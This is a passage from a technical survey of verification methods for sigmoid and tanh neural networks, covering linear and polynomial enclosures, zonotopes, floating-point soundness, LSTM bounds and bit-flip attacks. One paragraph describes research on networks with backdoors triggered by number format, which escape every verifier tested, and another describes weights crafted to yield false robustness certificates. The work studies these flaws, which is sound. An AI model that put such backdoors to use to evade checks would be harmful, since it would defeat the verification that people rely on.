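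The paper's formula for the spacing wrongly uses the upper slope g₂ in both terms. This makes no difference for a line, but for a quadratic with slopes from −0.1 to 0.2, the formula gives M = 0.2 instead of 0.35, which makes the spacing 1.75 times as wide as it should be. The enclosure is still sound in this example because the method has a safety factor of 2.

For straight lines, the four-point check is exact and requires much less computation than sampling. Sampling is useful for quadratics and higher polynomials, because the equation σ′(z) = g′(z) then has no simple solution. The certificate treats the computed samples as exact. Kochdumper and colleagues built their method into the CORA toolbox, which *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists among the tools that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.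 In double precision, a tiny increase in δ would cover the rounding error in the samples.

### What a curve gains over a line

A curve can follow the activation function much more closely than a line. On [1, 3], VeriNet's two lines enclose an area of 0.078. A quadratic through three well-chosen points of the sigmoid stays within 0.0016 of it, so a strip around this quadratic has an area of 0.006. At this accuracy the sampling tolerance of 0.001 matters, because it increases the strip's half-height from 0.0016 to as much as 0.0026.

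The verifier then needs a way to carry curves through the network. A polynomial zonotope extends an ordinary one by allowing powers and products of the noise terms, such as α₁²α₂, so it can describe curved and non-convex sets. For each neuron, Kochdumper and colleagues

- bound the pre-activation by an interval [l, u];
- fit a quadratic to the activation function on that interval;
- apply the quadratic to the polynomial zonotope;
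- add the fitting error as a new noise term.

They fit the quadratic by least squares at ten sample points or take a Taylor series at the interval's midpoint, and report that least squares is usually better for sigmoid and tanh.

A quadratic does not help on the example network. Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2], where σ(z) − ½ is an odd function, so the best quadratic has no z² term and is just a line. A cubic does help. The curve

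0.5 + 0.2433z − 0.0135z³

stays within 0.0026 of the sigmoid on [−2, 2], compared with 0.027 for the line of slope 0.204. Substituting z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and subtracting gives

f ≈ 0.4866x₂ − 0.081x₁²x₂ − 0.027x₂³.

This polynomial's maximum on the square is 0.4596, at (0, 1). Each neuron can add an error of up to 0.0026, so f ≤ 0.465, which proves the property f ≤ 0.48 without dividing up the square. Including the sampling tolerance of 0.001 for each neuron raises the bound to 0.467.

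The proof depends on finding the polynomial's maximum accurately. The quickest method bounds each term separately and gives 0.4866 + 0.081 + 0.027 = 0.595, which is useless here because it assumes that x₂ is 1 in the first term and −1 in the other two. *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) gives a similar example in which this method doubles the width of the true range. Tighter bounds usually require the verifier to split the set repeatedly, which takes a lot of computing time.

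Applying a polynomial of order o to a set with h terms produces on the order of hᵒ terms. To limit this growth, verifiers merge the smallest terms before each layer, which makes the set somewhat larger.

### Networks that steer a physical system

The extra computation is easiest to justify when a network controls something that moves. The controller reads the system's state at fixed intervals and issues a command that holds until the next reading. A verifier encloses all the states the system could reach by the next reading and uses this enclosure as the network's input region at that reading. Looseness in the enclosure therefore accumulates over time as well as from layer to layer.

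The pairing of commands with states also matters. For example, a drone may climb when it is too low and descend when it is too high. If the verifier stores only an interval of commands, it must also cover the case where the drone is too low and descending. A polynomial zonotope rules out such combinations when the state and the command share noise terms.

Taylor models are an older way to keep this information. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. Verisig 2.0 builds these models from a Taylor series for each sigmoid or tanh neuron. POLAR also uses Taylor models but approximates each neuron with Bernstein polynomials built from the activation function's values at several points.

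Kochdumper and colleagues compared these tools on controllers with sigmoid and tanh neurons. The table gives some of the times in seconds:

| Benchmark | Activation | Verisig | Verisig 2.0 | POLAR | Polynomial zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | tanh | failed | 48 | 25 | 8 |
| B2 | tanh | failed | failed | 3 | failed |
| B5 | sigmoid | 196 | 1,063 | 25 | 2 |
| ACC | tanh | failed | 1,512 | 312 | 2 |

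B1 and B2 are small systems with two state variables and two hidden layers of 20 neurons. B5 has three layers of 100 neurons, and ACC has six state variables. The times for the other tools come from earlier publications, where the tools' developers chose the settings and ran them on different computers. Hardware alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 100 or more on ACC. Kochdumper and colleagues attribute most of the difference from Verisig 2.0 and POLAR to the remainder intervals, which grow rapidly from step to step. Polynomial zonotopes are not always better, though, since only POLAR verified B2 with tanh neurons.

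### Raising the order where it matters

Higher-order polynomials give tighter enclosures but take much longer to compute, and most neurons don't need them. Ladner and Althoff start with a line for every neuron. If the resulting output set overlaps the unsafe region, they raise the polynomial order for part of the network and try again. They never split the input set or a neuron's range. As in Pulina and Tacchella's loop, a failed proof triggers the refinement, but no particular counterexample guides it.

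To decide where to refine, they multiply each neuron's approximation error by its sensitivity, the rate at which small changes in that neuron affect the output. A large error in a neuron with little influence can then count for less than a small error in an influential one. They refine one layer at a time. The number of terms depends on the highest order in the layer, so raising the other neurons to that order adds no terms. They also keep the best pre-activation bounds from earlier passes, since the quick bounds on a polynomial zonotope can get worse as its order rises.

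Ladner and Althoff tested six selection rules on randomly generated sigmoid networks. For the deepest networks, with eight activation layers, selecting by error times sensitivity gave the smallest output set in all ten cases. For the shallowest networks, with two activation layers, it did so in only one case, and selecting by the size of the error alone worked better. On deep networks, their refinement was up to a thousand times faster than raising the order everywhere at once.

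They also tested the method on an MNIST classifier with six hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons. They took ten images that lines could verify at a radius of 0.012 and increased each image's radius until lines failed. One refined enclosure then verified a radius of 0.0257, though another reached only 0.0125. The average time was 48 seconds. Because lines could already verify all ten images at the original radius, the test doesn't show how many more images refinement would certify in a full benchmark.

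The result is clearer for a control benchmark from the 2022 ARCH competition, which covers systems with continuous motion and discrete control. In this benchmark, a network must stabilise a quadrotor within five seconds. Verification with lines took 15 seconds and was inconclusive. Refining only the first activation layer, once, was enough to complete the proof in 296 seconds. POLAR, the only other tool known to Ladner and Althoff that could verify this benchmark, took 1,533 seconds.

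They prove that their enclosure converges to the exact output set if the numbers of passes and terms are unlimited and the sampling tolerance shrinks to zero. In their experiments with a limit of a million terms, merging eventually made some sets grow instead of shrink.

### Networks that run in floating point

The analyses so far concern σ as a function on the real numbers. A computer evaluates a slightly different function because it rounds after almost every operation, and its results depend on the number format and the order of addition. An enclosure that is correct for the mathematical network can therefore miss an output of the deployed one.

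The sigmoid is an increasing function, but it may not be increasing when computed in floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), an S-shaped alternative that takes less computation and is also increasing as a real function. In 32-bit arithmetic its value at 15 is 0.9375, but at the slightly larger input 15.0000029 it falls to 0.93749994. Interval propagation relies on activations being increasing, so for such an implementation the computed interval could miss a value by the last digit.

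Murray investigated whether errors like these can invalidate a certificate. He used an existing certifier that compares a network's margin with a Lipschitz bound in exact rational arithmetic. Its code is formally verified, but it assumes that the network also computes exactly. On three 32-bit image classifiers with ReLU neurons, he found certified inputs for which another input within the certified radius received a different label. These radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, too small to matter in practice. He found no failures at the usual radii.

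Murray then altered the weights to make rounding errors larger. He added one million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the changes nearly cancel, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding such large numbers rounds away much of the smaller signal. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier verified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at the standard radius. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network labeled differently. He found no false certificates at useful radii in natural networks, but someone who supplies the weights can create them.

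Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with backdoors that are triggered by the order or precision in which sums are computed. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, computed from left to right, equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic but 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. A neuron that computes this sum can therefore detect the number format and switch the network's behaviour. Every verifier they tested, including DeepZ and DeepPoly, missed at least one such backdoor. Their networks used ReLU, but the problem is not specific to ReLU, because the sum is computed before any activation function is applied.

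This result seems to conflict with Murray's description of DeepZ and DeepPoly as sound for floating-point execution. He assumes standard rounding rules, whereas Szász and colleagues require a guarantee for every number format and order of operations that a deployment might use. They prove that interval arithmetic in one order can miss a result that another order produces, and that the widening used by zonotope verifiers does not always prevent this. Anyone claiming floating-point soundness therefore needs to specify the format and, if possible, the order of operations.

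Accounting for rounding can also make the bounds looser. Murray compared his method with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool lost any certificates. In 32-bit arithmetic, GPUPoly's share of correctly classified and certified images on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.3% to 3.0%, even though the calculation allowed for less rounding in GPUPoly than it should have. The share for Murray's most accurate variant fell from 36.0% to 27.5%. GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding at every product, and these allowances build up through the network, while Murray's method adds one only at the output margin.

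Proving properties of the program directly would avoid the gap, but general software verifiers cannot yet do this reliably. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%. Supplying explicit code for functions such as tanh did not visibly improve the results.

Rounding error is too small to matter in practice for the example network. The network adds and subtracts only a few numbers of moderate size, so with a reasonably accurate implementation of the exponential function, its error in 32-bit arithmetic is well below 10⁻⁵, far less than the margin of 0.018.

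### Machine-checked proofs about the sigmoid

The formulas behind an enclosure can also contain mistakes, such as the missing bracket and the repeated slope. A proof assistant can catch these. Bryant and colleagues provided some of the mathematics for this in their analysis of the sigmoid, published in December 2025. Besides the derivatives and monotonicity mentioned earlier, they proved that σ(x) tends to 0 as x goes to −∞ and to 1 as x goes to +∞, and that its slope tends to 0 in both directions.

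Their formula for the derivatives could replace sampling for Taylor enclosures. It writes every derivative of σ as a polynomial in σ itself. The third, for example, is

σ‴ = σ − 7σ² + 12σ³ − 6σ⁴ = σ′(1 − 6σ′).

On [1, 3], the absolute value of the sigmoid's third derivative is at most 1/24. By Taylor's theorem, the error of the quadratic Taylor polynomial at z = 2 is at most (1/24)/6 ≈ 0.0069. The actual maximum error is 0.0068, so the bound is nearly exact, and it requires no sampling.

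Most of the paper concerns a different result, the universal approximation theorem. Under this theorem, one layer of sigmoid neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval as closely as desired. The constructive proof gives explicit weights and a sufficient number of neurons. The theorem describes what sigmoid networks can represent and does not verify any particular trained network. To check a verifier's enclosures, the proof assistant would also need an error bound for the computed exponential and the rules for valid chords and tangents.

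*TorchLean* (2026) covers more of the verification process. It is a framework in Lean 4, another proof assistant, that defines neural networks in both exact and finite-precision arithmetic. It supports interval and linear bounds and can check CROWN-style certificates, so a fast but unverified program can search for the bounds and only the checker has to be correct.

Murray checked his theory of rounding in a third proof assistant, Rocq, but the certifier he ran is a separate Python program with no formal proof. The theory requires activation functions that add no rounding error. ReLU meets this requirement because it returns either its input or zero, but sigmoid and tanh do not. Murray expects that including them would add one more error term to the bound.

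## Carrying the lines through the network

A pair of lines bounds a neuron in terms of its own pre-activation, but a verification query fixes only the range of the inputs. A verifier must therefore combine the lines for many neurons into one bound in terms of the inputs. CROWN and DeepPoly do this by backward substitution, replacing each neuron with one of its lines, layer by layer, from the output to the input. DeepZ and VeriNet work forward from the input.

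### Backward substitution

To compute an upper bound, the verifier starts with the output written as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line, and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line. This gives a linear expression in the pre-activations, each of which is a weighted sum of neurons one layer further back. The verifier substitutes those sums, collects the coefficients, and repeats the process until only inputs remain. For a lower bound, it swaps the two lines.

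The example network needs one round. Its output is σ(z₁) − σ(z₂), so the first neuron takes its upper line and the second its lower line. DeepZ's two lines on [−2, 2] have slope 0.105 and are 0.342 apart, which gives

f ≤ 0.105(z₁ − z₂) + 0.342.

Since z₁ − z₂ = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, this becomes f ≤ 0.210x₂ + 0.342. The maximum on the square is 0.552, so the proof of f ≤ 0.48 fails. The tangents through the opposite endpoints, which CROWN and VeriNet use on this interval, have slope 0.204 and are only 0.055 apart:

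f ≤ 0.204(z₁ − z₂) + 0.055 = 0.408x₂ + 0.055 ≤ 0.463.

This proves the property with one pair of lines per neuron and no splitting. The bound is only 0.0006 above the true maximum, because the maximum occurs at pre-activations of 1 and −1, close to ±0.917, where the tangents touch the curve.

The shared input x₁ cancels in both calculations because the lines keep it in the expression until the end, whereas interval propagation discards it before subtracting. The cancellation is complete here because the two lines have the same slope. With different slopes a and a′, a term (a − a′)x₁ would remain and add |a − a′| to the bound.

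| Enclosure | Upper bound on f | Maximum | Certified ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.523 |
| DeepZ's lines | 0.210x₂ + 0.342 | 0.552 | 0.869 |
| Endpoint tangents | 0.408x₂ + 0.055 | 0.463 | 1.044 |
| True values | – | 0.462 | 1.046 |

The radii take into account that pre-activation intervals are narrower on a smaller square. The exact Lipschitz constant certified a radius of 0.960, and DeepZ's lines give a smaller one.

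The last step, maximising a linear function over the input region, has a closed formula. If the region contains every x within distance r of x₀ in the ℓp norm, the maximum of c·x is

c·x₀ + r‖c‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp norm. For a box (p = ∞), q is 1, and the formula sums the absolute values of the coefficients because each input can move independently in its worst direction. For a Euclidean ball, the formula uses the ordinary length of c.

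### The recursion and its cost

Suppose that the current upper bound is c₁a₁ + … + cₙaₙ + d, where the aᵢ are the outputs of one layer. The layer computes aᵢ = σ(zᵢ) with z = Wa′ + b, where a′ is the output of the layer before. For each neuron, let αᵢz + βᵢ be its upper line if cᵢ ≥ 0 and its lower line if cᵢ < 0, and put sᵢ = cᵢαᵢ. The bound in terms of a′ then has the coefficients and constant

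c′ = sW,

d′ = d + Σ cᵢβᵢ + Σ sᵢbᵢ.

A neuron's coefficient can be positive in the bound for one output and negative in the bound for another, so the choice of line depends on both the neuron and the expression being bounded.

For a robustness query, the expression to bound is the difference between two scores. Zhang and colleagues mention in a footnote to the CROWN paper that subtracting the two rows of the last weight matrix first gives a better bound than bounding the scores separately. In the example, if σ(z₁) and σ(z₂) were the two scores, the tangents would bound the first above by 0.935 and the second below by 0.065, which gives an upper bound of 0.871 on their difference. This is worse than the 0.762 from intervals. Bounding the difference directly gives 0.463.

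When we bound n expressions at once, c becomes an n × n matrix, and going back through one layer of width n takes a matrix product with on the order of n³ operations. Going back through k layers takes on the order of kn³ operations. Every layer needs its own backward pass to find its pre-activation intervals, so the total for m layers is on the order of (1 + 2 + … + m)n³, or about m²n³/2. This explains the growth rate given earlier for CROWN. Doubling the depth quadruples the time, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. Interval propagation takes only on the order of mn² operations.

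CROWN can also use quadratic bounds on a neuron. Substituting them produces a quadratic function of the previous layer, which is easy to maximise only if it is concave. Zhang and colleagues ensure this by using linear upper bounds for neurons with positive coefficients and convex quadratic lower bounds for the others. They tested this version only on ReLU networks.

### Where the intervals come from

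The lines for a neuron depend on its pre-activation interval [l, u]. In the first hidden layer, each pre-activation is a linear function of the inputs, so the dual-norm formula gives its exact range. In later layers, the verifier treats each pre-activation as an output and bounds it by backward substitution through the layers already processed. It must process the layers in order, from first to last, because each backward substitution uses the lines for all earlier layers.

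These intervals are usually wider than the true ranges. *DualApp* (2022) points out that finding the true ranges is at least as hard as the original verification problem. The method is still sound, because lines that are valid on a wider interval are also valid on the true range inside it. But the lines also have to enclose parts of the curve that the neuron never reaches, which makes them looser, and looser lines widen the intervals in the next layer.

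If the example network feeds another sigmoid neuron with pre-activation 4f, the tangent bound gives that neuron the interval ±1.851, and interval propagation gives ±3.046. With endpoint tangents for the new neuron, the strip is 0.046 high on the first interval and 0.129 on the second, so an interval 1.6 times as wide makes the strip 2.8 times as high. DeepZ's bound gives ±2.206 and a strip height of 0.068.

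Changing the radius changes the intervals and therefore the lines, so a search for the certified radius repeats all of this for each radius it tries. This is why CROWN uses binary search, even though the dual-norm formula itself is linear in the radius.

### Going forward with zonotopes

DeepZ computes its bounds in one forward pass. Its zonotope has one affine form for each neuron, a centre plus weighted noise terms. The inputs of the example are x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so the pre-activations are ε₁ + ε₂ and ε₁ − ε₂. DeepZ's lines, with one new noise term for each sigmoid, then give

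a₁ = 0.5 + 0.105(ε₁ + ε₂) + 0.171ε₃,

a₂ = 0.5 + 0.105(ε₁ − ε₂) + 0.171ε₄.

Subtracting cancels the ε₁ term, just as x₁ cancelled, and gives f = 0.210ε₂ + 0.171ε₃ − 0.171ε₄. The absolute values of the coefficients sum to 0.552, so f lies within ±0.552, the same result as backward substitution with DeepZ's lines.

Both directions produce the same linear function and the same total error whenever they use the same lines and each neuron's two lines are parallel, because the slope then does not depend on the sign of the coefficient. Fast-Lin, an earlier verifier for ReLU networks, carries parallel lines backward. Singh and colleagues found that DeepZ was exactly as precise as Fast-Lin on a ReLU network with 610 hidden units, and up to 2.5 times faster. The endpoint tangents are parallel on [−2, 2], so they would also fit into a zonotope here, though backward substitution does not need parallel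 lines.

Most of the computation comes from the new noise terms. Each layer of n sigmoid neurons adds n terms, and every affine layer has to multiply the coefficients of all the accumulated terms by its weight matrix. The total computation again grows as m²n³ for a fully connected network. A ReLU neuron adds a term only if its interval crosses zero, so DeepZ takes longer on ReLU networks as the input region grows. For sigmoid and tanh, the number of terms does not depend on the size of the region, so the running time hardly changes.

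### One equation and an error matrix

VeriNet stores the same kind of information in a third form, which Henriksen and Lomuscio take from an earlier verifier called Neurify. For each neuron k, it keeps one linear function of the inputs, q_k(x), which gives the neuron's pre-activation if every earlier neuron follows its lower line. It also keeps a matrix E of possible corrections, where E_kh is the largest change in q_k(x) if neuron h follows its upper line instead.

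For an activation with lower line αz + β, VeriNet replaces q_k with αq_k + β and multiplies row k of E by α. It then appends to E a column containing the largest vertical gap between the neuron's two lines. An affine layer multiplies both q and E by the weight matrix and adds the bias to q. The upper bound on a neuron is q_k(x) plus the sum of the positive entries in its row of E, and the lower bound is q_k(x) plus the sum of the negative entries.

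In the example, q = 0.408x₂ for the output and the error row is (0.055, −0.055). The upper bound is again 0.408x₂ + 0.055.

The matrix stores one number for each gap, which gives the strip the same height everywhere. This loses nothing when the lines are parallel, but on [−1, 5] VeriNet's lines are 0.297 apart at the left end and 0.202 at the right. Using 0.297 throughout increases the enclosed area from 1.50 to 1.78. Backward substitution with the same two lines would avoid this increase.

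Keeping a separate entry for each neuron helps when VeriNet compares two scores. Suppose moving one hidden neuron to its upper line would raise a rival label's score by 0.3 and the correct label's by 0.2. Bounding the scores separately adds 0.3 to the rival's possible lead, because the neuron can then follow its upper line for one score and its lower line for the other. Subtracting the entries first adds only 0.1. The paper's lemma for this step has a sign error. It sums the negative differences, which gives a lower bound on the rival's lead. It should sum the positive differences, because a negative lower bound does not rule out a win for the rival.

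VeriNet also uses the entries of E to decide which neuron to split when a proof fails.

### DeepZ and CROWN on whole networks

Both verifiers date from 2018 and were among the first to handle sigmoid and tanh networks with thousands of neurons.

Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on the first 100 test images of each dataset, with ℓ∞ perturbations and parallel code on processors with 10 to 14 cores:

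| Network | Activation | Radius | Proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 3,010 units | sigmoid | 0.03 | 74% | at most 35 s |
| MNIST, fully connected, 3,010 units | tanh | 0.03 | 74% | at most 35 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4,804 units | sigmoid | 0.1 | 82% | at most 22 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4,804 units | tanh | 0.1 | 33% | at most 22 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 3,010 units | sigmoid | 0.0012 | 82% | at most 90 s |
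| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 3,010 units | tanh | 0.0012 | 46% | at most 90 s |

The paper's text gives the CIFAR-10 radius as 0.012, but the axis of the matching chart ends at 0.0012, so the text is probably missing a zero. The fully connected networks in the table were trained to resist attacks, which generally makes robustness easier to prove. The two CIFAR-10 networks were trained against attacks of different strengths, so their results don't show which activation is easier to verify.

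Zhang and colleagues measured CROWN differently. They searched for the largest radius they could certify for each of 100 random test images and averaged the results:

| Network | Norm | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | ℓ∞ | 0.0258 | 0.0212 | 0.0118 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | ℓ2 | 0.508 | 0.445 | 0.273 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | ℓ∞ | 0.00114 | – | 0.00055 |
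| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | ℓ2 | 0.0525 | – | 0.0254 |

The CIFAR-10 experiments left out sigmoid because those networks were much less accurate. Certifying the tanh network took 60 to 90 seconds per image on one processor thread, depending on the norm. Each radius excludes only one randomly chosen rival label, so a certificate against all nine would have to use the smallest of nine such radii.

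The tanh radii are about half the ReLU radii, but the difference could come from the networks as much as from the bounds. Each column belongs to a separately trained network whose true radii are unknown, and any sound method certifies smaller radii for a network that is easier to fool. The DeepZ and CROWN figures also cannot be compared with each other, because they come from different networks with different training.

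### Planes for the gates of recurrent networks

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step, so a verifier can treat the steps as layers that each also receive a new piece of the input. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) extended backward substitution to these networks and described its robustness guarantees as the first for recurrent networks. The final linear bound has separate coefficients for the input at each step, so a user can certify robustness to a change in a single word of a sentence while the other words stay fixed.

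The most common recurrent design, long short-term memory (LSTM), adds a difficulty. It carries a cell state c from step to step and updates it with gates:

c_t = σ(z_f)·c_{t−1} + σ(z_i)·tanh(z_g),

h_t = σ(z_o)·tanh(c_t),

where h_t is the output at step t, and z_f, z_i, z_g and z_o are pre-activations computed from the new input and the previous output. The update contains products such as σ(x)·tanh(y), whose factors depend on different variables. Bounding each factor by a line and multiplying would leave a term in xy, which the next substitution could not handle. The verifier instead encloses the whole product between two planes of the form Ax + By + C. Backward substitution then works as before. It chooses the upper or lower plane by the sign of the coefficient and passes A times that coefficient back to x, and B times it to y.

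Good planes are harder to find than good lines because the surface is neither convex nor concave and the best plane has no closed formula. Ko and colleagues search for the planes by gradient descent. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, report that this takes too long for practical tasks such as speech classification and has no guarantee of converging. Their verifier, Prover, finds a lower plane in three steps:

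- Sample points (xᵢ, yᵢ) from the rectangle of possible pre-activations.
- Use linear programming to find the plane that lies below the surface at every sample and has the smallest total gap.
- Lower the plane by the largest amount by which it exceeds the surface anywhere in the rectangle.

The third step makes the plane sound, because the samples alone cannot rule out a violation between them. The largest violation must be at a corner, at a stationary point along an edge, or at an interior point where the surface has the same two slopes as the plane. For σ(x)·tanh(y), the interior condition is

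σ′(x)·tanh(y) = A and σ(x)·(1 − tanh²(y)) = B.

This resembles the four-point check for a line. As the number of samples grows, the plane approaches the one with the smallest average gap.

Ryou and colleagues illustrate the method with one LSTM cell with a single input x in [−1.2, 1.2] and two outputs, h₁ and h₂. The task is to prove h₂ > h₁. All the gate pre-activations are x for h₁ and 0.5x + 1 for h₂. For h₂ = σ(o)·tanh(c), they obtain the lower plane 0.04o + 0.46c + 0.01. They give the range of c as [−0.79, 0.62], which must be an error, because the plane lies above the surface at c = 0. Here c is a product of two positive factors, and its true range is about [0.23, 0.77], where the plane is valid.

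Backward substitution through all the planes gives h₂ − h₁ ≥ −0.11. The true minimum is about 0.10, but this bound is too loose to prove that the difference is positive. Each plane is nearly the best available for its own product. Prover completes the proof by adjusting the planes together for this query.

*STR-Cert* (2024) reuses Prover's planes for the LSTM layers of networks that read text in images.

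### Weights that are intervals

All the methods so far fix the weights and let the inputs vary. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who changes the weights. Repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in the neighbouring rows. The networks store each weight as a 4-bit or 8-bit integer, and a single flipped bit can turn a weight of 85 into −43.

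Running DeepPoly once for every possible single-bit flip would take about 878,000 runs for a network with 109,700 8-bit parameters. The 2025 method instead replaces one parameter at a time with an interval [w_l, w_u] that contains all the values an attacker could produce, and analyzes the whole interval in one run.

The lines must then enclose w·σ(z) for every w in the interval. Let L and U be the neuron's usual lower and upper lines. Since a sigmoid is always positive, a larger weight always gives a larger product, so for w_l ≥ 0

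w_l·L(z) ≤ w·σ(z) ≤ w_u·U(z).

If both ends of the weight interval are negative, the lower line becomes w_l·U and the upper line w_u·L. If the interval contains zero, the verifier splits it there and analyses the two parts separately. It keeps halving intervals that are too wide for it to prove the property. Tanh needs more cases because its output can be negative, and a larger positive weight then gives a smaller product.

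The rule works with any valid pair of lines. Suppose that the first output weight of the example network can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1. With the endpoint tangents, the bound is

f ≤ 0.020x₁ + 0.429x₂ + 0.107 ≤ 0.556,

compared with a true maximum of 0.536. The two slopes now differ, so x₁ no longer cancels completely.

The experiments included MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each network had 360 tasks, covering 20 images, three input radii, two bit widths, and attacks that flip up to one, two or four bits of one parameter. In a third of the tasks the input radius was zero, so only the parameter varied. The interval analysis proved 347 tasks for the sigmoid network and 311 for the tanh network, compared with 302 for a ReLU network of the same size. An exact solver then proved 14 of the remaining ReLU tasks and refuted 10. The method has no exact solver for sigmoid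 and tanh, so 13 sigmoid tasks and 49 tanh tasks stayed open.

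## Choosing the lines for the whole network

The best pair of lines for a neuron depends on what the rest of the network does with its output. On [−2, 2], the least-area upper line for the sigmoid rises to 0.935 at z = 2, while the upper line with the endpoint slope rises only to 0.881, the sigmoid's maximum on that interval. If the network consisted of this one neuron, the endpoint-slope line would give the exact answer. In the example network, however, the least-area lines gave the better bound on f.

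The endpoint-slope lines also win in the example mentioned earlier from the 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues. The output there works out to

g(x₁, x₂) = 7σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂),

and the property to prove is g > 0.

| Lines on [−2, 2] | Upper bound on σ(x₁ + x₂) | Upper bound on f | Lower bound on g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least area | 0.935 | 0.463 | −0.075 |
| Endpoint slopes | 0.881 | 0.552 | 0.164 |
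| Best lines for each column | 0.881 | 0.462 | 0.307 |
| True value | 0.881 | 0.462 | 0.334 |

The paper's own figures for g differ slightly in the first two rows because it rounds the coefficients.

### Where a line has to be tight

With one hidden layer, backward substitution produces a linear function of the inputs, which reaches its worst value at some input x*. The final bound is the weighted sum of the lines' values at the pre-activations that x* produces. Each line therefore has to be close to the curve at one point, its neuron's pre-activation at x*. Its error elsewhere matters only if changing the lines would move x*.

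For the lower bound on g, x* is (−1, −1), where the pre-activations are −2 and 0. The first neuron's lower line should touch the curve at −2, as the endpoint-slope line does, because the weight of 7 magnifies any gap there. The second neuron's upper line should be as low as possible at 0, so the least-area line is best. The best choice for g therefore takes one line from each rule. For f, the worst case is at pre-activations of 1 and −1, so the best lines are the tangents at those points.

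Using a fixed rule amounts to guessing where each neuron's pre-activation lies in its interval [l, u] at x*. The least-area line is the valid line closest to the curve at the midpoint of the interval, so it suits a neuron whose pre-activation is near that midpoint. The endpoint-slope line suits a neuron whose pre-activation is at an endpoint.

These guesses work well for some networks and poorly for others. Zhang and colleagues computed certified radii for 100 random images on each of 20 sigmoid networks. VeriNet, which uses the least-area lines, had a larger average radius on 13 networks than DeepCert, which makes its lines parallel where one of them is the chord. DeepCert had the larger average on the other seven. The two averages never differed by more than 3%, probably in part because both tools use the same lines on intervals like [−2, 2]. A third tool, RobustVerifier, which builds its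 lines from a Taylor expansion at the midpoint, had the smallest average on all 20.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the pre-activation intervals that VeriNet and DeepCert computed on two networks with five hidden layers. VeriNet did better on one network and DeepCert on the other. In both cases, the tool with the larger radius mostly had narrower intervals, and its advantage grew from layer to layer. This is unsurprising, and it doesn't provide a way to predict which rule will produce the narrower intervals.

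### Network-wise tightness

Zhang and colleagues propose judging lines by their effect on the output. A choice of lines for all the neurons gives each output s a linear lower bound f_L,s and a linear upper bound f_U,s. The choice is network-wise tightest if, for every output, no other choice gives

- a larger minimum of f_L,s over the input region, or
- a smaller maximum of f_U,s over the input region.

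This definition applies to each output separately, so the tightest lines depend on the choice of outputs in the query. If the outputs are the scores of two labels, σ(x₁ + x₂) and σ(x₁ − x₂), the endpoint-slope lines are network-wise tightest because they give the exact range of each score. But if the verifier adds an output for f, the difference of the scores, the tightest lines are the tangents at ±1.

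Finding these lines is a convex problem when there is only one hidden layer. The pre-activation intervals are exact and do not depend on the lines. The conditions for a line to be valid on an interval are linear in its slope and intercept, and the upper bound on the output is a maximum of linear functions of the slopes and intercepts. Zhang and colleagues solve this case by gradient descent on the tangent points. For g, their algorithm finds the optimal bound of 0.307.

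A second hidden layer makes the problem non-convex. Backward substitution multiplies the slope of a line in one layer by the slope of a line in the next, and this product is not convex in the two slopes. For example, the product aa′ is 0 at (0, 1) and at (1, 0) but 1/4 halfway between them. The lines in the first layer also determine the intervals on which the lines in the second layer must be valid. A gradient method can still improve the bound, but it may not find the best lines.

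### NeWise and non-negative networks

For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues returned to a fixed rule, implemented in a tool called NeWise. The upper line must meet the curve at the right endpoint, and the lower line must meet it at the left endpoint. Each is the bounding line that does this with the least area between it and the curve. The upper line is the improved version of DeepPoly's line described earlier, with slope min(k, σ′(u)), where k is the slope of the chord. The lower line has slope min(k, σ′(l)). On [−2, 2], these are the endpoint-slope lines.

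The paper proves that this rule is network-wise tightest under two conditions:

- in the first layer, the weights attached to any one input are all positive or all negative;
- in every later layer, all weights are non-negative.

Under these conditions, all the neurons rise and fall together as any one input changes, so over a box of inputs they all reach their maxima at the same corner. Every upper line touches the curve there, so the upper bound on each output equals its true maximum. The lower bounds are exact for the same reason.

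The theorem is correct but less useful than it looks, because interval propagation is also exact for these networks. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the theorem by making all the weights in their example positive, and report an output range of [1.430, 10.570]. Interval propagation gives the same range, which is 12 times the range of one sigmoid on [−2, 2]. Running the network at two opposite corners of the input region would also give it. A robustness query also compares two scores, and subtracting one from the other brings back negative weights, so the theorem does not prove that NeWise's lines are the best for bounding the difference.

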